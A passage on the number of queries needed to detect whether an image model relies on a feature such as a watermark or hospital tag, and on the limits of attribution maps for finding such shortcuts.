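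$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

For $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five queries give a probability of $1 - 0.6^5$, or about 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially when features can change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a probability above 90% requires roughly 20,000 queries.

That figure covers every combination of values the ten pixels could take. Someone who already suspects the watermark can treat it as a single feature and compare the outputs with and without it, which takes two queries per picture. Adebayo and colleagues did this with the hospital tag. A map can suggest which region to test, but a blurred background or a missing watermark may never stand out enough for anyone to test it.
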